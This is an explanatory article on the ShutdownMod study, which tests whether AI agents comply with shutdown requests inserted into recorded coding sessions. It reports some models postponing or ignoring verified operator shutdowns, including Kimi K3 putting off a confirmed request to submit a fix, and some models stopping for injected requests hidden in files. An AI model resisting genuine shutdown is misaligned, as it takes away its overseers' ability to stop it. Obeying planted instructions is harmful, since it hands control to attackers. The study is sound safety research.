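A model that receives an unexpected shutdown request has some reason to doubt it, because it could come from an attacker. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) separate this doubt from unwillingness to stop. They take a recording of an AI agent at work, insert a shutdown request, and ask a model to continue from there. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request came from the authorised operator.

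They tested seven models on 150 recordings, making six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. Two sets of recordings came from the coding benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and a third, SWE-chat, from real sessions with software developers. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Failing to comply includes postponing the shutdown or carrying on with the work.

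Biyani and colleagues had also run a smaller test in which the models couldn't check the request. In another test, they hid stop requests in files and query results that the models read while working. A model should ignore these requests because they don't come from its operator. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no check | Stopped for a hidden request |
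|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of what looks like resistance in the third column may therefore be caution. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unverified requests, but it complied with every request it could check and stopped for only one of the hidden ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with nearly all genuine requests but also stopped for most of the hidden ones, so anyone who could write to a file it was reading could probably have stopped it. The set-up with signatures also named a trusted operator and reminded the model that it could check, so the comparison doesn't show how much the signature contributed.

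Caution doesn't explain every failure. On the real sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. These failures made up less than 1 per cent of all the tests on those sessions. In 18.5 per cent of the failures there, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, which was a harmless mistake.

The models' explanations mostly concern the request or the task. In 39 per cent of the failures on Terminal-Bench, the model said that the request looked suspicious. Most of these failures were Qwen's, and Qwen seldom used the signature check. On the real sessions, the most common explanation, at 26 per cent, was that the task came first. Kimi K3 once confirmed that a request was genuine, then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. Another request included a warning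 that Kimi K3 had nearly used up its budget, and the model treated the request as a reason to work faster.

On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent near the end, partly because more models wrote that they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, mainly because it became less suspicious. The same behaviour can therefore have different causes in different settings. A model's explanation is only weak evidence of the cause, and about half of the SWE-bench failures came with no explanation.
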